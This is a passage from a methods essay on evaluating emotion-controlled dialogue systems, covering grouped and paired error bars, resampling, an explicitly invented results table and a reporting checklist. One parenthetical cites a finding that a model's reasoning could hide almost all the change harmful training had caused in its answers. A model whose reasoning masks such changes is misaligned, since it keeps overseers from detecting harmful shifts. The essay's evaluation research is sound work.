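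Writing several references is expensive. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues reduced the cost by having a language model rewrite existing translations with the opposite formality. Professional translators checked 200 test examples for each target language, and the researchers kept only the ones the translators approved. This would be harder for emotions, because turning a happy reply into a disgusted one takes more than a small edit. One disgusted reference would show that the request is feasible, but a good reply could still be worded completely differently.

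### Comparing two methods

On the swapped test with DuLemon, DASC produced the requested emotion in 523 of 800 replies and Director in 495 of 800, a gap of 3.5 percentage points. If all 1,600 replies were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.4 points and the 95 percent interval would run from −1.2 to 8.2 points.

That calculation does not account for two features of the test. Both methods answered the same requests, so some requests were probably easy or hard for both. The 800 requests also came from only 100 contexts, and replies to the same context tend to succeed or fail for related reasons.

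Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that accounts for both features. When every context has the same number of requests, it simplifies to

standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ (D_c − D̄)² )

Here n is the total number of requests. D_c is the number of requests in context c that only DASC satisfied minus the number that only Director satisfied. D̄ is the average of D_c over the contexts.

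Zhang and colleagues don't report results for individual requests, so those in the example below are made up. DASC satisfies 68 requests that Director doesn't, and Director satisfies 40 that DASC doesn't, which matches the real gap of 28. In the last row, these successes are grouped by context. DASC satisfies four more requests than Director in each of 17 contexts, Director satisfies four more than DASC in each of 10, and the methods agree in the rest.

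| Treatment of the replies | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated sets of 800 | 2.4 points | −1.2 to 8.2 |
| Paired, requests independent | 1.3 points | 1.0 to 6.0 |
| Paired, requests grouped by context | 2.6 points | −1.5 to 8.5 |

A researcher who paired the requests but ignored the contexts would conclude that DASC was better. Grouped by context, the 108 disagreements amount to only 27 independent observations, and the gap could be due to chance. On a real reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping by passage made the standard error three times as large.

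Grouping can also narrow an interval. A model that gives the same reply to all eight requests scores 12.5 percent on any set of contexts, but the ordinary formula assigns that score a standard error of 1.2 points.

Resampling is a practical way to get the intervals. A program draws 100 contexts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the requests for each one, with the results of both methods and the baseline. It recalculates every score, repeats the process 10,000 times, and uses the middle 95 percent of each score's values as its interval. This also works for baseline-corrected control, which has no simple formula for its standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library of the same name for paired and grouped comparisons, which works from a table of individual test items.

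The groups used for resampling have to be large enough to keep together outputs that share a request, speaker or text. Zhou and Wu kept the three outputs for each request together when they resampled, but treated requests with the same speaker or text as independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six versions of each question and resampled whole questions.

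Grouping questions correctly does not make a small test reliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from resampling were also too narrow, as were intervals for grouped data. For a single percentage from independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval, which allows for small samples. For grouped questions, they prefer Bayesian methods.

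The best remedy is to test more contexts. If the last row of the table were accurate, a test would need about 425 contexts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 3.5 points. Generating more replies to each request helps less. In an example by Miller, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of extra answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

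Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two independent sets of outputs from the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much of a measured gap could come from random variation in the outputs. Neither this test nor resampling accounts for differences between training runs, so researchers who train their own models should train each one several times.

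### A complete set of results

The table below shows an invented test with 400 contexts, 100 for each of four reference emotions. Each context has four requests, one for each emotion. Raters rejected 200 of the 1,200 unmatched requests as unreasonable, leaving 1,000. People wrote replies to 100 matched and 100 unmatched requests. Brackets contain 95 percent intervals, and the last column compares the two methods on the same requests. Values are percentages except in the corrected control rows.

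| | No control | Method A | Method B | People | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested emotion, matched | 70 (66 to 74) | 91 (88 to 94) | 88 (85 to 91) | 96 (90 to 98) | −3 (−7 to 1) |
| Requested emotion, unmatched | 12 (10 to 14) | 56 (52 to 60) | 65 (61 to 69) | 90 (83 to 94) | 9 (5 to 13) |
| Corrected control, matched | 0 | 0.70 (0.62 to 0.78) | 0.60 (0.51 to 0.69) | – | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.02) |
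| Corrected control, unmatched | 0 | 0.50 (0.45 to 0.55) | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.65) | – | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) |
| Fluent, unmatched | 98 | 97 | 93 | 99 | −4 (−6 to −2) |
| Fits the context, unmatched | 92 | 84 | 74 | 93 | −10 (−14 to −6) |
| Emotion, fluency and fit together, unmatched | 11 | 45 | 48 | 86 | 3 (−1 to 7) |
| Question or statement changed unasked, unmatched | 15 | 18 | 31 | – | 13 (9 to 17) |

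The first row shows the usual reference-attribute test. Method A seems slightly better, but the interval for the difference includes zero, and the model without control already scores 70 percent.

B leads by nine points on unmatched requests, and the interval excludes zero. People succeeded 90 percent of the time, so unreasonable requests and grading errors cannot explain most of either method's failures.

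The two rows for corrected control show how a poor fit between request and context affects each method. Method A follows 70 percent of matched requests and 50 percent of unmatched ones, while Method B follows 60 percent of both.

B is more accurate on unmatched requests, but its replies are a little less fluent and fit the context much less often. People given the same kind of request wrote replies that fit the context 93 percent of the time, so most of B's unsuitable replies were avoidable. When a reply has to have the right emotion, be fluent and fit the context, B's lead shrinks from nine points to three, and the interval includes zero.

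The last row counts replies that switched between a question and a statement, compared with the uncontrolled reply. The 15 percent under "No control" comes from running the uncontrolled model twice, so it measures random variation. A is close to that level, while B changes about twice as many replies.

On emotion accuracy alone, A is better when more than 75 percent of requests match, and B is better when fewer do. But B has side effects, and its lead is small once quality counts, so A is the safer choice for a chatbot that picks emotions to suit the conversation.

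A paper that reports such a test should disclose:

- the requests it expects in actual use, any weights based on them, and how the researchers chose the contexts
- the number of contexts and of matched and unmatched requests, with accuracy for each attribute in both groups
- who judged feasibility, the rule for removing requests, and how each system did on the removed ones
- how the baseline differs from the controlled system, and all decoding settings, including whether the model reasons before answering (Kaplan found that reasoning could hide almost all of the change that harmful training had caused in a model's answers)
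- what the graders saw, how often they erred on unmatched outputs, and how the scores treat refusals and outputs with no clear attribute
- the unit of resampling and the number of training runs
- every output and grade, labelled by context and request, so that other researchers can make the paired comparisons that the published totals for DASC and Director don't allow
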